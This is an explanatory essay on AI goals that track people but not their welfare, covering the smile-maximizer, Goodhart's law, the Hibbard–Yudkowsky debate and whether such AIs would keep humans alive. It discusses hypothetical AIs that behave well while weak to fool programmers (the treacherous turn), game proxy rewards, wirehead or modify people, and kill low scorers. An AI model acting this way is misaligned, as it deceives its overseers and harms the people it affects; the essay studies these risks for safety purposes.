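# AI goals that refer to humans but not to their welfare, and whether they lead to outcomes worse than extinction

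## What it means for a goal to track people but not their welfare

In discussions of AI safety, an AI's goal is the state of affairs that its actions push toward. An AI might end up with a goal that refers to people but not to how well their lives go, such as one about smiles, approval, readings of pleasure in the brain, or whether somebody is alive. Researchers disagree about what a very powerful AI with such a goal would do. It might keep people alive in a dreadful condition, which some writers regard as worse than human extinction, or it might have no use for them at all.

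The standard example is an AI that engineers reward each time a person smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it tells jokes, solves people's problems and looks like a success. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, imagines the same AI once it far exceeds human intelligence and controls its own nanotechnology. It would no longer have to please anyone, because it could wire human faces into a permanent smile and start making copies of them. Yudkowsky was arguing against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines' basic source of reward should be human happiness, as shown by faces, voices and body language.

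The AI pursues the same goal throughout this story by different means. Its good behaviour at the start may be less reassuring than it looks. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a machine that simply counts smiles would get very few from contented programmers compared with the number it could later mass-produce. A machine that understood this would behave well mainly to keep the programmers fooled. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI cooperates while it is weak and then acts directly on its goal once it is strong. The passage is reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

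### Goals about people, indifferent goals and hostile goals

A human-referencing goal is one whose satisfaction depends on facts about people, such as their faces, words, brain states or number. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Some theories equate it with pleasure, others with getting what one wants or with a longer list of goods. A goal does not track people's welfare if they could fare much worse without changing its score. For example, a machine that counts smiles gives a frozen smile the same score whether the person is delighted or terrified.

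The usual point of comparison is an AI whose goal leaves people out. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People matter to this paperclip maximizer for two reasons, which Bostrom gave in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014): they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Both are reasons to kill people, but not to torment them or keep them alive. The philosopher Steve Petersen stresses in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that such a machine would act without "any actual malice".

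Petersen also shows that the line between the two sorts of goal is blurrier than it looks. Somebody has to decide what counts as a paperclip, including whether a clip can be 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it would snap in use. If a clip counts only when it has a reasonable chance of being useful, then there must be paper, and presumably people with papers to clip, and Petersen thinks the machine becomes much less threatening. So a goal can refer to people without naming them, and a goal that names people may turn out not to require any, as the AI understands it.

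A hostile goal tracks welfare very closely and aims to reduce it. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that contains an exact representation of everything humans value. A cosmic ray flips one sign in its memory, and the AI then minimizes what it was supposed to maximize. Reducing Suffering, researcher Brian Tomasik's website, uses the same example to illustrate a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost, but not quite, those its makers wanted. The smile-counter does not aim to reduce welfare, and any suffering it causes is a by-product. Tomasik expects suffering to be far less dense when it is a by-product than when an AI optimizes for it, though he still finds a universe full of by-product suffering terrifying.

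### How a proxy comes apart from its target

A smile is a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for the engineers' real goal of making people happy. They choose it because people who smile are usually happier than people who do not, and the things that make people smile are usually good for them.

A proxy this good can still fail, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an AI always takes the action that yields the most smiles per hour, and that 1,000 actions exist. For 999 of them, smiles and welfare match exactly, so an action that yields 7 smiles an hour adds 7 points of welfare. These actions are spread evenly from 0 to 10 smiles an hour. The remaining action freezes people's facial muscles in a smile. It yields 3,600 smiles an hour, one for every second, and lowers welfare by 100 points. A weak AI can think of only a random few of the 1,000 actions, while a strong one can think of them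 all.

| Actions the AI can think of | Chance that freezing faces is among them | Average smiles per hour | Average change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.6 | +4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 45 | +8.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 369 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3,600 | −100 |

When the AI chooses from ten actions instead of one, smiles and welfare both rise. An engineer watching at that stage would conclude that smiles are a good measure of welfare, and would be right about 999 actions in 1,000. As the AI chooses from more actions, smiles keep rising while welfare collapses. The proxy is as accurate as before across the whole list, but an AI that takes the highest-scoring action picks the one where the score is most wrong.

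This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. This happens in the table somewhere between ten and a hundred actions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of current AI systems, attributes the problem to coverage. Early in training, high proxy scores go with real quality, but hard optimization pushes the system toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Frozen faces are a similar case, since nobody who picked smiles as a measure had them in mind.

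Not every proxy has to fail this badly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the proxy is off by a huge amount compared with how often the true goal takes extreme values.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) mathematically analyze goals that score outcomes. They rate each outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer wants it. The present world, with an AI that does nothing competent, rates well above zero. A superintelligence that maximizes an arbitrary goal, one containing no information about what the designer wants, brings the rating to about zero because it rearranges everything into something that looks nothing like the present. A superintelligence that maximizes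 the exact negative of the designer's wishes typically brings the rating far lower.

Their main theorem is that a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a proxy will end up below a safety threshold unless the proxy carries a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's wishes. They set this threshold somewhere between the arbitrary-goal level and the present. The proof unrealistically assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the AI generalize within clusters of similar outcomes. They also prove that, under mild conditions, at least one proxy improves on the present if the AI's abilities are limited enough, which is similar to the result in the row for ten actions above.

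The theorem does not determine how far below the threshold a bad proxy falls. Marklund and colleagues have in mind catastrophes that are worse than the present but better than the arbitrary-goal level. A goal about people is neither arbitrary nor the opposite of what people want, so where it falls on this scale is an open question.

### Expression, brain states and survival

Human-referencing goals come in three kinds, according to which fact about people they pick out.

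- An expression goal is about outward signs such as smiles, praise or agreement.
- A brain-state goal is about an inner state as the AI measures it, such as activity in the brain's reward system.
- A survival goal is about people being alive, safe or uninjured, whatever their lives are like.

Bostrom's example of a treacherous turn belongs with the brain-state goals. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers and earns money, but then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more fully and reliably. Stimulating people's brains directly to produce pleasure or contentment, without their consent, is called forced wireheading. On a theory that equates welfare with pleasure, the sponsor may be doing very well, so whether this goal fails to track welfare depends partly on one's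 theory of welfare. *Complexity of value*, an article on why human values don't reduce to a single one, describes a more extreme case. A weak AI that cares only about happiness may still give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier, but a powerful one ends up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

A survival goal may be less safe than it sounds, because "alive" also has disputed borders. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became a public controversy. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her position.

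The same instruction can lead to different kinds of goals. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI told to make people smile, which might target their facial muscles or their neurochemicals. Bostrom calls either result perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its author's intent. The AI may also settle for a substitute, such as a picture of a smile. A substitute is anything other than a living person that satisfies the goal as the AI understands it.

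### Worse than death and worse than extinction

A condition is worse than death if continuing to live in it is worse for the person than dying. An outcome is worse than extinction if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and putting nothing of value in their place. Yudkowsky calls the risk of such an outcome hyperexistential, and his benchmark is a universe full of paperclips.

A fate worse than death for one person does not entail an outcome worse than extinction, because the outcome includes everything else that happens. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a deliberately crude calculus that shows the difference. A mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0, and a mostly unhappy life as −1. Suppose that an AI leaves 7,000 people with happy lives and 3,000 with lives so miserable that they would be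 better off dead. The sum is +4,000, so by this count the outcome is better than an empty world.

Some people will reject the sum because they think no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture. Others will say that extinction should count as less than zero, because killing people who already exist is bad in a way that never creating them is not. On that view, it is harder for any other outcome to be worse than extinction.

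Sotala and Gloor also define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a vastly larger scale than all suffering on Earth so far. In a large enough population, the suffering of a small fraction could reach that scale while most lives went well. An s-risk therefore need not be worse than extinction by the simple count either.

### The argument

Here is the argument that a goal about people could be the worst kind of goal for an AI to have.

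1. An AI acquires a goal that refers to people.
2. It becomes powerful enough to pursue that goal without human consent.
3. The best way to satisfy the goal uses living, conscious people.
4. Their condition is worse than death.
5. The whole outcome is worse than extinction.

We assume premise 2 here and examine the other four. The AI's power is the kind Bostrom attributed to the first superintelligence, which might be able to bring about almost any outcome and thwart anyone who tried to stop it. Without that power, people could notice the frozen faces and switch the machine off.

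Each of the remaining premises could be false, with different results. If training does not give AI systems goals of this sort, the smile-counter is only a thought experiment. If a substitute satisfies the goal better than living people do, the AI has the same reasons to kill everyone as a paperclip maximizer. In one of Yudkowsky's versions of the smile story, his answer to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), the AI covers the universe in molecular smiley-faces, which require no human face. If people stay alive and conscious but can bear their condition, the outcome may be closer to what Bostrom called a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. If their condition is unbearable, whether premise 5 follows still depends on how many people are in that condition and what else the future contains.

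Yudkowsky expects most simple goals to "merely" kill everyone, and says that far fewer would lead to anything worse. Tomasik argues that an AI with a goal closer to human values is more likely than a paperclip maximizer to fill the world with creatures like those humans sympathize with, which can suffer.

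## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and the dispute over it

The proposal that Yudkowsky attacked comes from *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer-graphics journal. Hibbard predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon after. He wanted to decide in advance what those machines would value. He thought it hopeless to rely on rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

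He turned instead to reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things out and does more of whatever earns it a reward. Rewards would play the part that emotions play in animals, and Hibbard wanted the machines' emotion to be unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex machines as a permanent source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as rewards.

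Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. If nine people score 8 for happiness and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and killing the tenth person raises it to 8. He therefore warned against reducing the machine's values to an average, and used as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest, since even a machine that only wanted people's company might force itself on them.

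Hibbard wanted human welfare, or something close to it, but he proposed to hard-wire a detector of its outward signs. That makes his proposal an expression goal with some predictions attached.

### Euphoride and mannequins

In May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, and Yudkowsky challenged him to describe one regulation in enough detail that it could be enforced.

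Hibbard set out his proposal on 29 May. It would require any machine that learns and can carry out more than a set number of operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. He guessed that the limit might be 10^15. An algorithm would define happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train it on faces, voices and body language. The government could either run the only permitted project itself, like the Manhattan Project, or license private ones and place inspectors in their design teams.

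Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imaginary drug that evidently produces euphoria, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the means to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried.

These two failures are very different for the people concerned, because on euphoride they are alive and their faces are happy, while in the mannequin story they are gone.

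The next day Hibbard gave one answer to both. He argued that intelligence consists in having a model of the world and using it to predict the long-run results of actions, so a machine that grabs at the nearest reward isn't intelligent. He said an intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He offered himself as an example. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and his model of the world had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

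Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a drug gives a person 16 happy hours a day for a week, after which addiction leaves 2 happy hours a day. A life with friends and decent work gives 8. A machine that maximizes happy hours over the next day chooses the drug. Over ten years, the drug yields 7,398 happy hours and the ordinary life 29,200, so a machine that looks that far ahead chooses the life, as Hibbard said it would. But if the drug never wears off and does no damage, it yields 58,400 happy hours, and the far-sighted machine chooses it too. Hibbard's answer therefore works for drugs with harmful after-effects, but euphoride presumably has none.

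Hibbard would still refuse to give his wife that drug, because he cares about more than her voice. He expected "any truly intelligent AI" to develop the same kind of care, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into a rich love of its mother. But he did not explain why this must happen in a machine whose reward still depends on the original signals.

Hibbard had a better point, which was that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any goal that engineers define by things a machine can observe, and so gives no reason to single out happiness. Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute had escaped the problem only by leaving its own value terms undefined, which would let an AI designer read anything into them. Yudkowsky accepted the general conclusion and wrote that, if he were given to passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design as invariably fatal. Hibbard replied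 that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by making it unintelligent.

### Smiley faces and tanks

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later post by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, quotes the key passage. In it, engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky asks whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human and, if so, whether a superintelligence with this network hard-wired into it would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Loosemore points out that these questions were not rhetorical, because Yudkowsky went on to answer yes.

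Smiley faces had replaced the mannequins and the drug had been left out, so the debate that followed was mostly about an AI whose goal doesn't require living people.

Yudkowsky supported the example with a story about the US Army, which he tells more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers want a neural network that spots camouflaged tanks. They have 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and they train the network on half of each. It classifies the other 100 photos correctly. The Pentagon then tests it on photos of its own, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

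This story may not be true. Yudkowsky never found an original source and calls it a parable "which might or might not be fact". It still illustrates a real feature of supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples that people have labelled. Success on test photos is good evidence that the machine will succeed on further photos of the same kind, but it may fail on photos that differ from them in some way.

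On 5 June 2006 Hibbard complained to the mailing lists that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that read faces better than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would "certainly not" fool it. He also said he had since replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that keeps learning, so Yudkowsky should criticize the newer design.

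Yudkowsky replied the next day that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the Army's photos, would have made the same mistake of learning the weather. He argued that people call this result stupid only because they compare it with what the programmers wanted. The AI doesn't inspect its code and return it to the programmers if it looks wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." A young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so it never does anything that would prompt its makers to correct it on that point. By the time it can, the many smiley faces will outweigh its makers' few frowns.

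### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky made his case most clearly in a letter of 12 June 2006. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but denied that this settled anything.

A machine can tell two pictures apart by comparing them pixel by pixel. To classify them, it needs a rule for which ones count as a smile, and that rule has to come from somewhere other than the pictures.

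He reversed the tank story to illustrate this. In his version, researchers want a network to detect the weather. They train it on the same photos and labels, using a slightly different learning method, and are dismayed when it learns to detect tanks. They might complain that a really smart machine would know a sunny day from a cloudy one, but the photos and labels are the same whichever result they want.

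The letter also contained two lists of examples, one that the AI learns from and one that it is given only after it has become superintelligent. The negative training examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, which would not teach a machine that a frowning person is not a smile. *Magical Categories* improved the lists by replacing the dogs with frowns.

| Example | When the AI meets it | The rule the programmers want | Another rule that fits the training |
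|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Training, labelled positive | Positive | Positive |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Training, labelled negative | Negative | Negative |
| A fourth smile | Later | Positive | Positive |
| More frowns and cats | Later | Negative | Negative |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | Later | Negative | Negative |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Later | Negative | Positive |

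Both rules get every training example right, as do others, so no one can tell from the training which rule the machine has learned.

There are 4 possible black-and-white images with just two pixels. A rule assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. If someone labels two of the images, 4 rules still fit the labels. For either of the remaining images, 2 of those 4 rules give yes and 2 give no.

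Yudkowsky does the count for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 pixels. There are 2^65,536 possible images, a number almost 20,000 digits long, and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. Without some prior leaning towards certain rules, which computer scientists call inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every possible image. Every successful learner has such a bias, and the difficulty for programmers is that the machine's bias may not match their own.

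More intelligence does not help here in the way Hibbard hoped. A machine that counts smiley faces as smiles has learned a rule that its makers would reject, even though it has not misread the world or its training data. More intelligence will help it satisfy that rule.

Counting the possible rules shows that the labels do not guarantee the right one, but it does not show that a machine will learn a wrong one. Children face the same huge number of rules, yet they learn what a smile is from rather few examples. How often a real learner goes wrong depends on its bias toward some rules over others, which cannot be determined by counting rules.

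Yudkowsky expected trouble with smiles and happiness in particular because people draw the borders of these concepts partly by what they care about. Someone sorting artworks might say that the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard is sure that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile. Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard is imagining a machine that will act on the answer, and Hibbard knows what he doesn't want it to do.

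Yudkowsky thinks this leads to two mistakes. People underestimate how complicated their concepts are, because they are unaware of most of the mental work that decides what a concept includes. They also let their own values guide their search for plans, so they overlook plans that they would hate but a clever machine might choose. The result is what he calls a "magical category", a simple word that is supposed to convey everything the AI needs to know.

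### Hibbard's defence

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even the simple networks in the tank story could learn the difference, and that face-recognition systems were already identifying particular people in surveillance video.

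The objection has some force against the example of molecular smiley faces, because anyone who thinks of them in advance can add a few to the training data and label them negative. But Yudkowsky is worried about the cases that nobody anticipates.

Hibbard's argument fails against the general problem, at least for the 2001 design. In that design, relatively simple machines produce the recognizer, and engineers fix it in place before the superintelligence exists. The two abilities in Hibbard's contradiction therefore belong to different parts of the system. The planning part could correctly distinguish a smiley face from a person while the recognizer kept rewarding smiley faces. Hibbard's own account in the same reply allows for this, since he describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, an AI can become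 very good at achieving its goals without those goals being corrected.

Hibbard made a better case in his letter of 15 June. He accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was the right way to put the requirement, and argued that a machine could meet it. People constantly depend on agreeing about what things are, and they agree well enough to understand one another. They argue about borderline cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. In his view, a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them.

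This reply addresses both the table of smiles and the smiley faces. It supplies information missing from the labels through continuing correction from people. But it depends on the "if", because the machine now has to recognize agreement, and something other than a person might produce the outward signs of agreement too. Yudkowsky made this objection to Hibbard's 2004 design, which was based on human agreement.

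Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky had treated one algorithm as if it represented all of reinforcement learning. Hibbard used the term for a type of problem that many methods might solve, including some not yet invented. He counted evolution as an example, since survival and reproduction reward mutations, and the scientific method as another, since successful predictions reward theories. He thought human brains also learn by reinforcement, and they are plainly intelligent. He therefore believed the failure of one primitive network proved very little.

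Hibbard was right that it proved little, but Yudkowsky's count of rules applies to any method that learns from labels. Yudkowsky complained in his first letter that Hibbard could always promise a different algorithm without the problem, and had shown none. In 2006, neither man could give the demonstration the other asked for. Yudkowsky could not show that every learner would pick a bad rule, and Hibbard had no learner that would reliably pick a good one.

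Hibbard had already withdrawn part of the plan. On 7 June he repudiated the idea that engineers should hard-wire the recognition of humans and their emotions, although he was not certain that hard-wiring would end badly. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the AI recognizes people and their feelings as accurately as any human does and keeps relearning as people change. It models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another, and it gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It cannot improve its score just by changing the number of people, and it follows a rule for scoring death. Hibbard defended related points in a side exchange with Robin Lee Powell, another list member, which turned to the brain's pleasure centres.

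Yudkowsky called these changes "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and said he saw no important difference between the designs. He dismissed the changes too quickly, because a recognizer that keeps learning, unlike a fixed one, can learn about objects that appear after its makers have finished it, for as long as people can correct it and their corrections still affect it. Yudkowsky had already explained why he thought this period would end, but the newer design at least gives people a chance to correct the recognizer, which the older one does not.

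### The error Hibbard admitted

In the comments on *Magical Categories*, one reader who accepted Yudkowsky's general point also objected to the smiley faces, calling them one of the stupidest examples available. The reader thought it far more plausible that an AI would put a blissful drug in the water supply, which is more or less the euphoride scenario from 2003.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in the same comments that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he also agreed with Hibbard in part, because he thought that forming reliable, deep abstractions might be the key to intelligence. Another reader extended this point, arguing that a machine that forms such abstractions will distinguish smiley faces from happy people, so if it still fills the universe with smiley faces, the cause must be something other than a mistake.

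Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that a superintelligence would be intelligent enough to understand human values, but an earlier AI might not be, even if it could program well enough to build its own superior successors. If engineers have to settle the AI's goal at that earlier stage, the later understanding comes too late to help. His reply also answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, since the AI that doesn't understand human values and the one that rules the galaxy can be the same system at different times.

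In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his proposal was wrong, because an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but now considered it moot.

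Hibbard's brief concession matters because it assumes that the AI correctly recognizes both human beings and their satisfaction, so the failure does not depend on a bad classifier. The people still exist at the end, but the AI has changed them to raise its score. Yudkowsky described a similar failure, in which even a perfect smile classifier leads an AI to wire up human faces. The euphoride half of their 2003 exchange had brought the two men close to agreement on this point.

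### What Yudkowsky's argument was about

Readers on the forum LessWrong have since argued about whether Yudkowsky refuted Hibbard's actual proposal or a weaker version of it. Hibbard's defenders say he wanted machines to learn what happiness is, while Yudkowsky's argument assumed their goal would be to produce smiles. Others answer that the AI in Yudkowsky's argument would know what people wanted but have no reason to care.

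The first group is right about the book chapter. The chapter's network processes faces, but Hibbard's proposal also included voices, body language and predictions of future happiness, health and wealth. The 2003 mannequin example was a fairer test, because mannequins can move and speak as well as smile.

The second group can point to the letter of 12 June, in which Yudkowsky expressly grants that a superintelligence could see the difference. But *Magical Categories* does not read like an essay about an AI that understands and doesn't care, because Yudkowsky writes there that the real problem "is one of communication". He means the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. He also jokes about people in the 1950s who thought they could make a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing games. The joke has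 aged badly, since DeepMind's AlphaZero later became superhuman at chess by training a network on games against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, sees a more modest use for the argument, which is to show laymen that happiness is not simple to program. AI researchers should mostly know this already, since all concepts are complicated and depend on context, and getting human values right is then a special case of getting AI right.

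Good language models gave the question some practical importance. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should lead Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares to consider alignment easier than they had before. He knew their usual reply, that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and he accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His claim was about a third problem, between understanding human values and caring about them.

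Barnett called the problem value identification. Solving it requires an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI that understands human values does not by itself provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 comes close to being one, because anybody can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He cited a talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called that a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect language models to fail in this way, since they generally do what people mean.

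Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argued that getting a concept into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into its predictions, and that the complexity of human values makes the first task harder because there is so much to convey intact. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim that Yudkowsky rebutted.

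Another commenter paraphrased Barnett as saying that human values would now be easy to specify, because a short piece of code could call GPT and ask it what is good. The commenter objected that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A critic of this comparison pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows nothing about its situation, while a language model built into the AI doesn't have these limitations.

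Another commenter framed the issue in a way that recalls Yudkowsky's discussion of inductive bias. If the AI already has a rich model of the world that includes human values, the question is which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to pick out within that model. "Whatever people approve of" may do as well in training as "whatever is good for people".

Vojta Kovarik, also in the comments, thought that current language models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but he doubted that a powerful AI would care robustly. To do so, it would have to generalize correctly instead of maximizing human approval, and its concern would have to persist under much stronger optimization.

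Evidence from language models supports Hibbard on a point that looked doubtful in 2006. Machines can learn to classify roughly as people do, including in many cases their makers never labelled, without being powerful enough to take over the galaxy. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to command language this well before it matched humans in general scientific ability. Hibbard's plan depended on this order, since it required a good recognizer to exist before the dangerous machine did.

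A language model's sensible answers about ordinary outcomes don't fix the plan's second stage. The model has passed something like the tank researchers' test, which used photos resembling the ones they trained with. Hibbard wanted to use the recognizer's verdict as the reward for a far stronger machine, which would then search through outcomes nobody has seen for the ones that score highest. Yudkowsky was right that good behaviour beforehand is little evidence of what such a search will find. He was also right that understanding the difference between human happiness and a high score gives the machine no motive to stop.

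Yudkowsky and Soares raise a version of this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes their concern that training may leave an AI with alien drives that look harmless at first but turn catastrophic once the AI is more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. The essay argues that this concern is serious but less alarming than they think, because engineers don't need to build an AI with long-term goals that they would be happy to see it optimize extremely hard. Hibbard's design, by contrast, gives a superintelligence one long-term goal, everybody's happiness, and depends on that goal being safe however hard the machine pursues it.

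## Whether such a goal needs living people

An AI that maximizes a score looks for whatever yields the most points from the resources it has. If it earns points for smiles, it will make them in whatever way counts and uses the fewest resources. Living people use a lot of resources per smile, because they need food, air and space, and they aren't smiling for most of the day. The AI will therefore keep them alive only if no method that uses fewer resources counts.

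Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources. A picture of a smile takes 0.001 units, a piece of living face tissue takes 1, and a whole living person takes 100.

| What counts as a smile | Cost of each | Number the AI can make | Living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of a smile | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A piece of smiling face tissue | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A whole person who smiles | 100 | 10 | 10 |

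The rows differ only in how they define a smile. The AI is equally powerful in each and wants smiles just as much. In the top two rows, it would produce no people even with a million units instead of a thousand.

The AI's preference for real people over substitutes has to outweigh the extra resources that people require. If all three things count, the AI must value a person more than 100,000 pictures before it uses any resources on people. An AI that valued one person as much as 50,000 pictures would still make only pictures.

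In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes a similar point about farm animals. People haven't taken cows apart for their atoms, partly because nobody can yet turn those atoms into something more useful than a cow. The horse population fell dramatically after cars arrived, and the remaining horses survive because some people like them. To keep people alive, an AI would likewise have to enjoy having them around more than any "plethora of puppets" it could build from their bodies.

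Even the bottom row doesn't protect anyone alive today. If the AI could breed smaller, more placid people who needed only 50 units each, it would have a reason to replace everybody, because it could then have 20 smiling people instead of 10.

### Which goals keep present people alive

If pictures or tissue are enough to satisfy the goal, the people alive today die. If simulations are enough, the outcome is harder to assess, because a simulated person might be a person. The AI would then have no need of human bodies. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that keeping people physically alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. The AI may not need to scan anyone, since it can write simulated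 people from scratch and make them as crude as its goal allows. One of Greenblatt's readers expects that an AI with some leftover goal about humans would usually end up with low-quality simulations that praise its work all day.

Another reader, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, roughly estimates how much computation an AI would give up by keeping human bodies. The reader assumes that matter could in principle perform 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, and that a minimally comfortable person needs 100 times their own weight in matter. An 80-kilogram person would then need 8,000 kilograms, which could otherwise perform about 10^39 operations every second. All the world's computers would need about three billion years to do as many.

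A goal about particular people protects them much better than a goal about a kind, such as "human beings". A goal about a kind treats its members as interchangeable, so purpose-made people can replace the present ones. In Bostrom's example, the AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and a picture of the sponsor or a happier stranger would not satisfy it. But this goal does not protect anyone else, and it requires a rule for when the sponsor is still the same person. The AI could discard his body if the rule required only his memories, or alter his mind if it required only his body.

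The outcome also depends on whether the goal adds up scores or averages them. An AI that adds up scores over a kind will make as many members of that kind as it can, choosing those that take the fewest resources, and will replace existing people with them. An AI that averages scores can gain by killing low scorers, as Hibbard warned. If four people score 9, 8, 6 and 5, it does best to kill all but the first. That person is safe only until the AI can make somebody who scores 10. The result changes if the goal is in effect about particular people, so that the average is always over the same four and a dead person scores zero. Killing the lowest scorer then lowers the average from 7 to 5.75, so the AI has a reason to keep all four alive.

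A cap gives an AI less reason to find substitutes. An AI whose goal is just five smiles can get them from five living people using 500 of its 1,000 units, and a million pictures would not raise its score. It may well use people who already exist. But it has no use for anyone beyond the cap, and with eight billion people alive, a cap of a thousand protects one person in eight million. The AI might also use all its remaining resources to make sure that it has its thousand, and everyone else would then be an obstacle.

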